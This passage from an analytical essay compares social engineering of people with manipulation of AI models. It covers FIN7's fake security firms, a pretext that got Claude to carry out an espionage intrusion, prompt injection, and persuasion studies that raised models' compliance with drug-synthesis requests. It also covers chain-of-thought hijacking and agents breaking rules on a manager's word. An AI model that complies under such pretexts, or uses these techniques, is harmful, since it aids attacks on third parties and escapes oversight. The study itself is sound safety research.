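The website also supported the story. It listed several of FIN7's actual victims as clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Members of Notorious International Cybercrime Group "Fin7" in Custody*. A recruit who looked up the company whose network he was working on could have found it on his employer's client list.

We know most about one recruit, Fedir Hladyr, whom the group hired as a systems administrator in August 2015. Sophos, a security company that covered his plea agreement, reported that he thought he was joining a legitimate firm. He admitted that he quickly realised Combi Security was part of a criminal enterprise, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *High-level organizer of notorious hacking group FIN7 sentenced to ten years*. He stayed, became a manager in an organisation of more than 70 people, and went to prison.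 It isn't clear how many other recruits FIN7 deceived, or for how long.

The 2018 arrests exposed Combi Security, so FIN7 created another company, Bastion Secure. Recorded Future's *FIN7 Recruits Talent for Push into Ransomware* describes how Bastion Secure tried to hire someone who was a source for Gemini Advisory, a fraud-research firm that Recorded Future owns. By then FIN7 was moving into ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.

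Bastion Secure hired in three stages. First, an HR representative interviewed the recruit over the messaging app Telegram, and nothing in the interview seemed wrong. The recruit then received practice assignments, using software that both honest testers and criminals use, and an offer of security training. In the last stage, the company gave the recruit access to a supposed client's network and asked for information about its administrators, shared files and backups.

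Recorded Future thinks FIN7 deceived its recruits because honest staff are cheaper than criminals. Bastion Secure offered $800 to $1,200 a month, a normal starting salary for such work in the region, whereas a knowing accomplice would expect a share of the ransom. The low pay probably also made the job more believable. Combi Security's senior people earned much more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Level Member of Hacking Group Sentenced to Prison* notes that Andrii Kolpakov, the supervisor in the indictment, earned far more than he could have made in a comparable legitimate job in Ukraine.

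### What each of them could have noticed

A job seeker who looked up Bastion Secure would have found reassuring information, most of it true but about other companies. Its name resembled those of several real security firms, and one of its listed addresses had belonged to a real company with a similar name. FIN7 had copied most of its website from a legitimate British firm.

A more persistent check would have exposed Bastion Secure. Gemini's researchers contacted the managers of the Moscow building where it claimed to have an office and learned that the company was not there. The Hong Kong companies register had no record of it either. Some pages of its website showed error messages in Russian, which was odd for a firm that claimed to be based in England.

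Claude had fewer ways to check. It could presumably have looked up a security firm in its web browser, but this wouldn't have shown that the user worked there. It could have asked for a signed authorisation, which the operators could have forged. It might have been able to contact the target, but an AI agent that asked strangers whether its user was authorised to test their systems would cause problems for honest testers. Anthropic doesn't describe Claude asking for any proof.

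The work itself also contained warning signs.

| Target of the pretext | Warning signs | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Combi Security's staff | No real customers; a team that wrote deceptive emails; shared files full of stolen passwords and card numbers | Foreign police arrested three senior members in 2018, and the publicity closed the company |
| Bastion Secure's recruit | No meeting or phone call; no legal documents for the client's network; a heavy fine for installing antivirus software; tools chosen to avoid detection | The recruit asked questions, left, and gave researchers files that they traced to FIN7 |
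| Claude | Targets in several countries at once; tasks that involved reusing stolen passwords, creating a secret account and sorting copied data by intelligence value | The sustained activity triggered detection, and Anthropic banned the accounts |

Many of these signs are ambiguous. Honest testers also collect passwords and create secret accounts to show a client how far an intruder could get, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools. The client's permission makes the work legal, but it isn't visible in the technical tasks. The same pretext could therefore be used on both a programmer and a language model, since either could do the work carefully and well without learning who had authorised it.

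Bastion Secure also gave itself away over permission. In The CyberWire's *FIN7 repositioning focus into ransomware* (2021), Gemini's Ilya Volovik recounts that the recruit asked for the legal paperwork behind the first real assignment, and the company replied that the recruit was asking too many questions. Earlier details that had seemed slightly odd, such as the unfamiliar tools and the lack of phone calls, now looked like evidence of a crime. The accumulation probably mattered, since none of the earlier details had been enough to make the recruit leave.

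The GTG-1002 operators seem to have prevented this kind of accumulation by dividing the work. A copy of Claude that only had to check whether a password worked had nothing earlier to reconsider. FIN7 similarly separated its staff into teams. Volovik says that criminals commonly hire programmers to write a piece of code without telling them what it is for.

But division of labour can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept its working context across sessions lasting several days and sorted one technology company's stolen data with little human direction, so some copies must have had a fairly good view of what was going on. A human tester who had to rank a client's secrets by their value to a spy would probably have asked why.

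On this evidence, the human targets look harder to fool than Claude, because Hladyr understood the situation quickly and the Bastion Secure recruit left at the first real assignment. But they are only two people, one of whom faced criminal charges, while the other was in contact with a firm that investigates fraud. Nobody has published a compliance rate for either scheme, so we don't know how many programmers unknowingly worked for FIN7 or how many copies of Claude refused.

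It is also unclear whether the pretext changed what Claude took the requests to be. Anthropic writes that the operators "convinced" Claude, but its only evidence is that Claude did the work. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes changes a model's assessment of harm and sometimes gets the model to comply without changing that assessment. People outside Anthropic can't tell which happened with Claude. Once Hladyr understood what Combi Security was, he was in roughly the second position, except that he had a salary as a reason to continue.

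If the pretext did work by misleading Claude, the failure is more like a human error than a response to a meaningless string is. Anyone who acts on what other people say can be deceived by a consistent lie, however well they reason. How soon the target notices that the facts no longer fit the story is therefore a better test of judgment than whether the lie works at first.

### The drive-through argument

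The essay on Schneier's site offers a general account of why people notice sooner. Someone pulls up at a drive-through restaurant, orders a burger, and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the money in the till. No worker would do it, but language models fall for the equivalent. (The essay uses "prompt injection" for attacks by a model's own user as well as for instructions hidden in other material.)

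According to the essay, people judge a request by several kinds of context. Perceptual context is what they see and hear, relational context is who is asking, and normative context is what is appropriate in the situation. They weigh these against one another, so a restaurant worker might follow the rules even though a customer is shouting. Instinct, experience of whom to trust, and workplace training all inform this judgment. The essay also describes an "interruption reflex" that makes people stop and reconsider, and perhaps ask the manager, when something feels off.

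A language model receives all of this as tokens. The essay's central claim is that models therefore flatten the different kinds of context into "text similarity" and lose track of who is speaking and in what role. It adds that developers reward models for answering rather than admitting ignorance and for pleasing the user, and train them mostly on ordinary cases rather than the rare ones that attackers look for. The essay concludes that current models are "far more gullible than people" and that prompt injection probably can't be prevented in general with today's technology. It leaves open how much of the problem comes from the models' design and how much from their training.

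The claim about perceptual context has good support. Fortune (2025) describes attacks that hide commands in a web page, in text that an AI agent reads but a person can't see. These attacks couldn't con a person, who would never receive the message. The claim about relational context is also plausible because, as with the restructuring email, a model has to rely on training to tell its user's orders from a stranger's.

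The claim about normative context is weaker. "Text similarity" poorly describes a model that still marks a request as harmful when a meaningless string has got it to comply. The essay also concedes that a chatbot will answer correctly if someone describes the restaurant and asks whether the worker should hand over the money. The model can therefore state the norm but, according to the essay, can't tell whether it is really running a drive-through or discussing an imaginary one.

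This seems to be the essay's best point, and it connects the espionage campaign with the killing in Kuala Lumpur. The recruiters needed weeks of rehearsals to convince two women that a real attack was a performance. A language model often can't tell whether a situation is real, because real tasks, tests and stories all reach it as text, so an attacker can exploit that uncertainty without having to create it.

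### Long cons

The essay acknowledges that people get fooled and gives three examples. In the "big store" cons of the Depression era, teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses to draw in a victim. In modern "pig-butchering" frauds, online scammers build trust slowly before taking the victim's money. In the third example, a con artist telephoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and got managers to mistreat their own staff. According to the essay, successful scams are often slow because the con artist has to wear down the victim's sense of the situation.

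FIN7's companies fit this well. Bastion Secure was a big store for job seekers, with offices, an HR department and a contract to sign. It supplied all three kinds of context: a professional website, an employer, and a trade in which breaking into networks is normal. The recruit's interruption reflex worked, but only at the last stage, after the interviews, practice assignments and paperwork. It was triggered by the recruit's knowledge that testers need written permission, which a worker new to the trade might not have known. Hladyr's case shows a different limit, because he noticed that something was wrong but continued anyway.

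But deceiving people doesn't have to be slow. The police impostor needed one long phone call, and the fake chief executive needed less than an hour. False urgency is also a standard part of fraud against adults, even though the essay lists it, along with flattery, among the tricks that "wouldn't fool a third-grader".

A better explanation may be that a con works as long as the con artist controls what the victim can see. FIN7 did this with a website and a hiring process, and the impostor on the phone does it by keeping the employee too busy to call anyone else. Keeping that control takes effort because people normally have other sources of information, such as colleagues, memories and a search engine, and sooner or later one of these contradicts the story. A model that someone has just started up may have almost no information except what the attacker typed. If so, part of the difference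 that the essay attributes to flattened context would exist even in a model that understood context perfectly, and giving models more independent information would help.

### Is prompt injection a kind of social engineering?

OpenAI goes further than the essay in comparing models with people, defining prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. In December 2025, according to Fortune, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, an AI news site, called the comparison misleading.

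That objection has some merit, since a bare command to ignore previous instructions doesn't deceive the model about anything. The comparison works much better for attacks that use a believable pretext.

OpenAI argued in its March 2026 post that the shift towards such pretexts makes it unsafe to rely on filters alone. Companies often recommend placing a filter between an AI agent and the outside world to separate malicious text from ordinary text. OpenAI says these filters usually miss the more developed attacks, because recognising one means recognising a lie, often without the necessary information. A filter that looks for strange characters would have let through every message Bastion Secure sent to its recruit.

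The essay is also more pessimistic than OpenAI about preventing these attacks. It calls prompt injection unsolvable for agents built on current language models, and suggests that resistance will need fundamental scientific advances. OpenAI says its safety training already makes ChatGPT refuse in most of the cases the company knows of, but gives no counts. It expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would.

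More intelligence should help a system detect false stories that contradict themselves or the facts at hand, but it should help much less against a consistent lie when the system has no other source of information. The drive-through worker's advantage over a chatbot may come more from being able to see the customer and call the manager than from being more intelligent.

In practice, the essay and OpenAI recommend similar precautions. The essay proposes that a drive-through AI handle only food orders and pass everything else to a manager. This would limit the damage from a successful lie, much as the refund caps do in OpenAI's example.

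These precautions assume that the agent works for someone honest and that the liar is an outsider, such as a customer after a refund. With GTG-1002 and FIN7, the liar gave the orders, and neither group would have limited its own attack. Limits have to come from someone the attacker doesn't control. In GTG-1002's espionage campaign this was Anthropic, which could see a pattern across many sessions that no single task revealed. FIN7's staff had no such provider monitoring their work, and it took the FBI and police in several countries to arrest their managers.

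## Authority, commitment and other social pressure

The operators behind the espionage campaign lied to Claude about who they were. A target who knows most of the facts can still be pressured by the authority of the person asking or by what the target has already agreed to. Psychologists have studied both kinds of pressure in people since the 1960s, and some have recently tried the same methods on language models.

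### Milgram's volunteers

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for a supposed study of memory at Yale University. Each volunteer played a teacher who read out word pairs for a learner to remember. For each mistake, the teacher had to give the learner an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time to 450. The learner was an actor, and the shocks weren't real. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in the room urged him to go on.

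In the best-known version, all 40 volunteers went to at least 300 volts and 26 of them (65%) went to 450. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

The 65% is only one of many results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the end. The rate depended heavily on the arrangements:

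| What Milgram changed | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else worked the switch while the volunteer read the words | 37 of 40 |
| The volunteer had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
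| The volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Most of the 40 volunteers who could choose the voltage evidently did not want to hurt anyone, so the instructions made a large difference in the other versions. Who gave the instructions also mattered. When an actor posing as another volunteer took over from the experimenter and merely suggested higher shocks, 4 of 20 volunteers gave the highest shock. Volunteers were much less obedient when fellow teachers refused, but Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect when fellow teachers pressed them to obey.

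Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2006 and published the results in 2009 as *Replicating Milgram*. To protect his 70 volunteers, he stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. In Milgram's experiments, 79% of those who went past that point continued to the end, so Burger could estimate how many of his volunteers would have done the same. He found obedience only slightly lower than in Milgram's experiments. Unlike Milgram, he found that seeing someone else refuse made no difference, although his volunteers saw one person refuse and Milgram's saw two.

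### What the volunteers believed

Critics of Milgram accept that people flicked the switches but dispute why. If many volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, they weren't choosing to obey an order to torture someone. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts.

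Recordings of 91 conversations held just after the sessions support the same conclusion. Most of the obedient volunteers justified continuing by saying they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims about obedience* (2019). These statements are weaker evidence, because someone who has just apparently tortured a stranger has a strong motive to say he didn't believe it was real. In Milgram's follow-up survey, a little over half of the volunteers said they had fully believed the shocks were real.

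Haslam (a different Haslam) and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the research. The experimenter had scripted prompts for reluctant volunteers. Telling them that the experiment required them to continue tended to work, but telling them that they had no choice usually made them refuse. Haslam and Reicher call the volunteers "engaged followers", who helped a cause they thought worthwhile, and point out that many thanked Milgram afterwards.

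Their account has critics too. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) cites recent work in which people obeyed just as often when the cover story was a commercial marketing test instead of a memory study. It also points out that obedience was among the highest in a version of Milgram's experiment where social psychologists judged that volunteers would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter.

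The dispute affects any comparison with machines because it leaves three possible explanations for the same behaviour: deference to authority, doubt that the harm is real, and belief in the cause. A model that complies with a harmful request might do so for reasons resembling any of these, or none. Doubt about the harm has a fairly obvious machine counterpart, since a model often can't tell a test from a real task.

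### Nurses, householders and restaurant managers

Psychologists have also found obedience outside the laboratory. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone nurses on hospital wards and ask for 20 milligrams of a drug for a patient. They had invented the drug and put it in the cabinet with a label stating a maximum dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules forbade nurses to take such orders by phone, and the drug wasn't on the approved list. Of 22 nurses, 21 would have given it if an observer hadn't stopped them. When Hofling described the situation to other nurses, nearly all of them said they would refuse.

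The result depends on what the nurses know and whom they can ask. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar order with a drug that nurses knew well, and let them consult colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 went ahead.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, also in 1966, showed that agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a large one. They asked Californian householders to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. Of those approached for the first time, 17% agreed. Among people who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject, 76% did. Freedman and Fraser suggested that agreeing to the small request had led people to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with such things. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. But when Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the research in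 1983, they found only a small effect overall, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

Over about a decade ending in 2004, one or more telephone callers posing as police officers used authority and gradually escalating requests to persuade managers of American restaurants and shops to detain and strip-search employees. Police connected about 70 cases. In the best-documented one, at a McDonald's in Kentucky in April 2004, the caller told an assistant manager that an 18-year-old employee had stolen a customer's purse. He began with requests that a real officer might make, such as having the employee empty her pockets, and moved on to having her remove her clothes. He also claimed to have the assistant manager's boss on another line.

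The call lasted about three hours. The assistant manager asked a man to watch the employee, and he sexually assaulted her on the caller's instructions. The call ended after a maintenance worker was asked to take a turn and refused. The assistant manager then phoned her boss and learned that her boss had been asleep. A jury later acquitted the only man charged with making the call.

The maintenance worker had not agreed to any of the earlier steps, and what the caller wanted from him was plainly wrong. That may be why he refused when others hadn't, although he may also have been harder to intimidate. The 70 cases don't give a compliance rate because nobody knows how many managers hung up.

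### Seven principles tried on models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini has studied salespeople, fundraisers and others who persuade for a living, and sorts their methods into seven principles. Two of them are authority and commitment. The others are liking (people help those they like), reciprocity (they return favours), scarcity (they want what is running out), social proof (they do what others do) and unity (they help members of their own group).

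Cialdini and colleagues then tested the seven principles on language models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The objectionable request was always for instructions to make a regulated drug or a chemical used in making one. The researchers chose the six substances from US government lists, each from a different category.

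For each principle, they wrote a message that used it and a control message of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and message type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full instructions, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against two people's ratings. The rates below count partial help as compliance.

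| Principle | What the persuasive message added | Control | With the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble to help the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A sign that time is running out | 54% | 63% |
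| Social proof | A remark that others commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A relative asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Every principle raised compliance. When the results are broken down by model, compliance rose in all 21 comparisons, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that with one substance Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when a sister did.

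These rates depend partly on which substances were tested. After a pilot, the researchers kept only substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, because persuasion can't raise a rate of 100% and may not move a rate of zero. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the 35.3% rate doesn't measure how often the models help with drug requests in general, and persuasion may have much less effect on requests that the models refuse firmly.

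An earlier test by much the same team found a larger effect. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested the principles on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model without a reasoning step. Across 28,000 conversations asking the model to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug, the principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%. For the insult request, the commitment technique raised compliance from 19% to 100%.

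Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues do not find the drop surprising, since the later models could reason and the later request was more serious. Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that newer models seem harder to persuade but that he would be surprised if the problem ever went away.

### How much of this is social pressure?

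Meincke and colleagues call the models' susceptibility "parahuman", meaning that the models behave as if they had human social motives. They base this on the finding that techniques known to work on people also work on models. But they didn't test their messages on people, so nobody knows how people would have answered. Many experiments support Cialdini's principles, but most of them tested whether people would do favours, buy things or give to charity, rather than whether a chemist would give a stranger a recipe for a drug.

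Some of the messages would also be odd as attempts to pressure a person. In the authority condition, the model plays a chemistry student, and a scientist who died decades ago walks up and questions the student. The model first has to accept this scene, so the test combines authority with role-play. The reciprocity condition compares a user who wrote out some notes by hand with one who photographed them, a very small difference in how much the model would owe. The unity result can be explained without group loyalty, because a stranger who asks a student about making drugs is more suspicious than the student's sister asking the same thing.

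Scarcity is harder to compare between people and models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that they hid a sign of an approaching restart among dull technical details because newer models detected open time pressure. A deadline works on an employee largely by leaving no time to check the story. The hidden sign did not shorten the model's time to answer, unless it led the model to think for less time, and the model could not check anything whether the pressure was open or hidden.

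Compliance in the table also depended heavily on wording that has nothing to do with the principles. The seven control messages, which were not supposed to persuade, had compliance rates between 19% and 57%, a range more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The control for social proof already mentioned that the subject came up in university courses, and it had a higher compliance rate than the persuasive versions of authority, liking, reciprocity and unity.

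The control for commitment was the bare question, which worked 47% of the time. An attacker would have done slightly better by asking plainly than by using the unity message, and much better than by using the authority, liking or reciprocity messages. Each principle did help compared with its own control, but in these four cases the story around it, such as the scene with the student, seems to have lowered compliance more than the principle raised it. Meincke and colleagues warn that their results don't rank the principles, because the effects varied with the wording. Their claim that well-known persuasion tactics are enough for a malicious user calls for the same caution, since most of these messages worked less often than the bare question.

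The scarcity, social proof and commitment messages did beat the bare question, with commitment highest at 83%. Commitment is also the easiest principle to explain without any social motive. A language model continues the text so far, so it is more likely to answer a request in full if a similar request has already been answered in full. Householders who had displayed a tiny sign perhaps came to see themselves as helpful, whereas the model may only have been continuing a pattern. An experimenter could test this by having a different speaker give the earlier answer. If the effect stayed the same, consistency with one's own past behaviour would have little to do with it.

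### Models given orders

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested authority more directly by giving models subordinate positions. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, models played both parts in conversations between people of unequal rank, using 14 pairs of roles such as principal and teacher or police captain and lieutenant. One character asked the other for something a model should refuse. Human judges confirmed that almost all the pairs were unequal.

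The six models complied more often with a superior than with a subordinate, but by only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5, for example, complied with 5.2% of requests from subordinates and 7.4% from superiors. Rank had a somewhat larger effect on persuasion. When one character tried to talk the other out of an opinion, superiors succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 points more often.

A gap of two or three points is hard to interpret. Another model judged whether each answer counted as compliance, and human raters agreed with it only about 80% of the time. The paper also reports the gap for Llama 3.1 70B as 2.1 points in one table and 1.1 in another. Within each family of models, though, the larger model had the smaller gap. When the researchers explained the effect to GPT-5 and told the model not to show it, GPT-5 complied with almost no requests, whoever made them. Similar instructions made much less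 difference to the smaller open models they tested.

Milgram's volunteers responded much more strongly to rank, but the comparison is unfair. They had come to a famous university, and a scientist stood next to them urging them on. The model's request came from a superior in a simulated chat who had no power to punish it. The model was also asked to do different things, some as mild as telling a dirty joke.

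Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) stayed closer to Milgram's original experiment in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*. They ran eight versions on 11 open models, with 30 trials of each, and most of the models reached or came close to the highest shock before refusing. Some expressed distress but continued, as many of Milgram's volunteers had.

Part of this obedience came from the software around the models, which required answers in a fixed format. A model that refused sometimes didn't follow the format, so the software discarded the refusal and prompted the model again, and it might comply on a later try. Milgram's experimenter also didn't accept the first refusal, but the volunteer knew that he had already objected. The discarded answer may leave no trace in what the model reads next, in which case each retry gives the model another chance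 to wrongly comply.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy also suspect that a long series of shocks sets up a pattern that the model keeps following regardless of what the words mean. The same explanation might account for the commitment result. The models may also have recognised the experiment. Milgram's study is in many textbooks, so a model might go to 450 volts by copying the people in them, as one open model seems to have done with the disease problem.

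AI agents at work face a more ordinary kind of authority. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents would follow a rule when breaking it carried a fine. In every model tested, compliance collapsed if a manager authorised the breach or the board had a policy of cutting costs. An employee might well do the same, and might be right to if the manager really had the authority. The danger, as with FIN7's programmers, is being unable to tell a real authorisation from a false one.

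The same experiments suggest that commitment can also strengthen a refusal. Among agents ordered to resist manipulation, those that had held out against an employee's pressure were more likely to hold out later against a manager, especially if the employee had pressed hard. Some of this is probably selection, because agents that resist strong pressure were likely firmer to begin with. Violations also persisted. After pressure had led one model, Kimi, to break the rule, it returned to following the rule in only 20% of cases, a lower rate than when it had broken the rule unprompted.

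Among people, status can outweigh competence, but models seem to differ in this respect. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, found that when models were equally able, the one with the lower stated status deferred to the other. Status made no difference when the weaker model ranked higher.

### Did models learn this from people?

Like *Guarding the Guardrails*, Meincke and colleagues suggest that models picked up these responses from human text. They add that later training would reinforce the responses, because people who grade models' answers tend to prefer polite and cooperative ones. They call this "the most plausible account" but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

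One of their observations supports it. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it reads that people in a survey recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. Social proof works best on people when the others are similar to them, so a model with its own tendency to follow peers should be influenced most by other AIs. A system that learned from text written by and about people would be expected to follow people instead. Meincke and Shapiro gave no figures, however, and a model might also ignore a survey of AIs because such a survey is strange.

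In the 1950s, Solomon Asch studied conformity by asking people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, although they almost never made such errors alone. Some later said that they had known the right answer but didn't want to stand out.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of social pressure has "no meaningful analog in the LLM setting". Its test asks a model to choose between two words, then asks again after reporting that a group of other participants all chose the word it had picked less often. Conformity grew as the reported group grew to five, and changed little between five and ten. Asch found a similar pattern, with conformity levelling off after three or four actors. But the other participants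 in the model's test don't exist, so it can't be embarrassed in front of them. It may treat their choices as information about which word is right, which is one reason people conform, or it may be repeating a word that has appeared several times.

To test the proposed cause, researchers would need to change the training and see whether the susceptibility changes. In the closest test so far, Vijjini and colleagues compared models at two stages of the training that follows the initial training on text. Rank affected compliance about equally at both stages, and they conclude that the effect comes mainly from the initial training and from the conversation itself. But both versions had already been trained on examples to act as assistants, so that step could still be responsible. Nobody has tested whether these appeals still work on a model trained on text without deference or returned favours,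 and such text would be extremely hard to produce.

### Does thinking it over help?

If social pressure works by triggering a quick response, thinking first should weaken it. The models that Meincke and colleagues tested showed some sign of this in their reasoning. In the liking condition, a model sometimes wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when a model detects a tactic it tends to do the opposite, and "compliance rates plummet". They therefore had to hide the approaching restart.

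This makes the 16-point effect harder to interpret. The researchers measured it after adapting the messages to avoid detection, so a clumsier attacker would probably do worse and a more patient one better. It also doesn't show what reasoning contributed, because all three models had reasoning switched on and the only comparison is with an older model and a different mix of requests. Running the same messages with reasoning switched off would have been a better test.

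In January 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more systematic test of deliberation. Letting OpenAI's early reasoning models think for longer made many kinds of attack less successful, often reducing the success rate nearly to zero, without any training on those attacks. Longer thinking helped less when the rules were ambiguous about a request, since the model could then reason its way to either answer. They also described attacks that made a model think less or think unproductively.

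Tong Wu and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that longer thinking can also protect open models, but found that it makes them more vulnerable if an attacker can see or interfere with the intermediate steps, because each extra step is another place for something to go wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reported that putting a long stretch of harmless reasoning before a harmful request could make several leading reasoning models less likely to refuse. Models can also come up with excuses while thinking, as o1-preview did when it reasoned that a harmful question was merely historical.

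People also use deliberation to excuse themselves. Many of Milgram's volunteers talked and argued before giving the next shock, and those who told him they were glad to have served science had found a reason to approve of what they had done. Haslam and Reicher argue that such people weren't acting thoughtlessly, so telling them to think harder might not have stopped them.

Recognising a tactic helps people resist it, though not automatically. In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to spot advertisements that used false authorities, such as an actor dressed as an expert. The training worked best when the researchers first showed the students that such an advertisement had fooled them, because most had assumed that it only fooled others. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found in 2010 that shoppers who dismissed a shop's compliments as insincere still had a warmer gut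 reaction to the shop than those who had received none. The models that Meincke and Shapiro describe seem to react more sharply than these shoppers once they notice a tactic.

Noticing manipulation also takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani showed in 2000 that people who are busy with another task are less likely to see the motive behind a salesperson's flattery unless that motive is obvious. The impostor on the phone relied on this by giving the manager one instruction after another. A reasoning model doesn't have that problem with a short message, because it can reread every word before it answers. But the manager could have called her boss at any point. When she finally did, she ended the hoax by learning that her boss had been asleep, which she couldn't have found out by going over the caller's words again.

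## Phishing and deceptive web pages: people and AI agents put to similar tests

Meincke and colleagues tried their persuasive messages only on models, but web pages allow a direct comparison with people. A shopping site can show the same pre-ticked box to a human customer and to an AI agent shopping for someone, and an experimenter can count how often each leaves it ticked.

Deceptive designs, also called dark patterns, are features of a web page or app, such as pre-ticked boxes, meant to steer users into choices they did not intend. A 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer agencies abroad, cited in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined. In 2021, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz reported that such designs made Americans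 more likely to accept a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted it on a neutral screen, 26% on a mildly manipulative one and 42% on an aggressive one.

### How a web page reaches an agent

An agent of this kind is a language model connected to software that operates a browser. Ersoy and colleagues describe a cycle of three steps. The software first captures the page. It then sends the model the capture, the user's task and some standing instructions, and the model outputs an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. Finally, the software performs the action, which changes the page. The cycle repeats until the model judges that the task is finished.

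Some agents capture a web page only as a screenshot. Others read its underlying code, or the simplified outline that browsers produce for assistive technology. Many combine these and draw numbered boxes around the buttons in the screenshot, so that the model can choose a button by its number.

A stranger can exploit this cycle in two ways. One is prompt injection, which gives the agent orders, sometimes in text that a person looking at the page can't see. The other is a deceptive page designed for human customers, which works on an agent that does what a hurried customer would do. Deceptive design can therefore pass the test of input, because people and agents face the same trap, but a hidden instruction can't.

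### Two tests with opposite results

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserts a trick into a live shopping site as the page loads. It has 313 tasks on 55 sites, such as ordering a pizza or putting a particular fleece jacket in the basket, and uses nine types of trick. Five agents and 29 people attempted the tasks. The people, whose median age was 25, each did 10 to 20 tasks in a room on a university campus. They thought they were in a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of the 29 believed that the tricks came from the websites.

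People avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. A statistical test found no detectable overall difference.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) got a very different result in *DECEPTICON*. They used 600 tasks on websites generated by a language model and 100 on saved copies of real sites. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. On the generated sites, the tricks worked on people 31.0% of the time and on six agents between 59.6% and 78.5% of the time. On the copies of real sites, they worked on people 33.4% of the time and on agents between 55.0% and 71.4%. On versions of the generated pages without the tricks, both people and agents completed nearly every task, so the agents' results were not simply due to trouble using the pages.

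People fell for about a third of the tricks in both studies, whether they were students in a laboratory or paid participants at home. Recruitment is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, although the tricks were different and the similar rates may be partly luck.

The choice of model doesn't explain the gap between the two studies either, because both tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 fell for 32% of the tricks in SusBench and 71% of those on DECEPTICON's generated sites. The software around GPT-5 differed, but a DECEPTICON agent that used the same browser software as three SusBench agents, with a different model, still fell for 60%.

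The tricks and the tasks remain to be considered. The table shows how often each group fell for three kinds of trick that appear in both studies. Results for DECEPTICON's generated sites are on the right.

| Type of trick | SusBench: people | SusBench: agents | DECEPTICON: people | DECEPTICON: agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options already selected or added | 56% | 63–87% | 55% | 50–86% |
| Claims about what other customers do | 9% | 6–7% | 18% | 60–94% |
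| An unwanted step presented as required | 8% | 8–17% | 34% | 46–72% |
| All types in the study | 33% | 32–38% | 31% | 60–79% |

The studies found similar results for preselected options, which worked on people more than half the time and on most agents even more often. Their results differ sharply for claims such as "40 people are viewing this".

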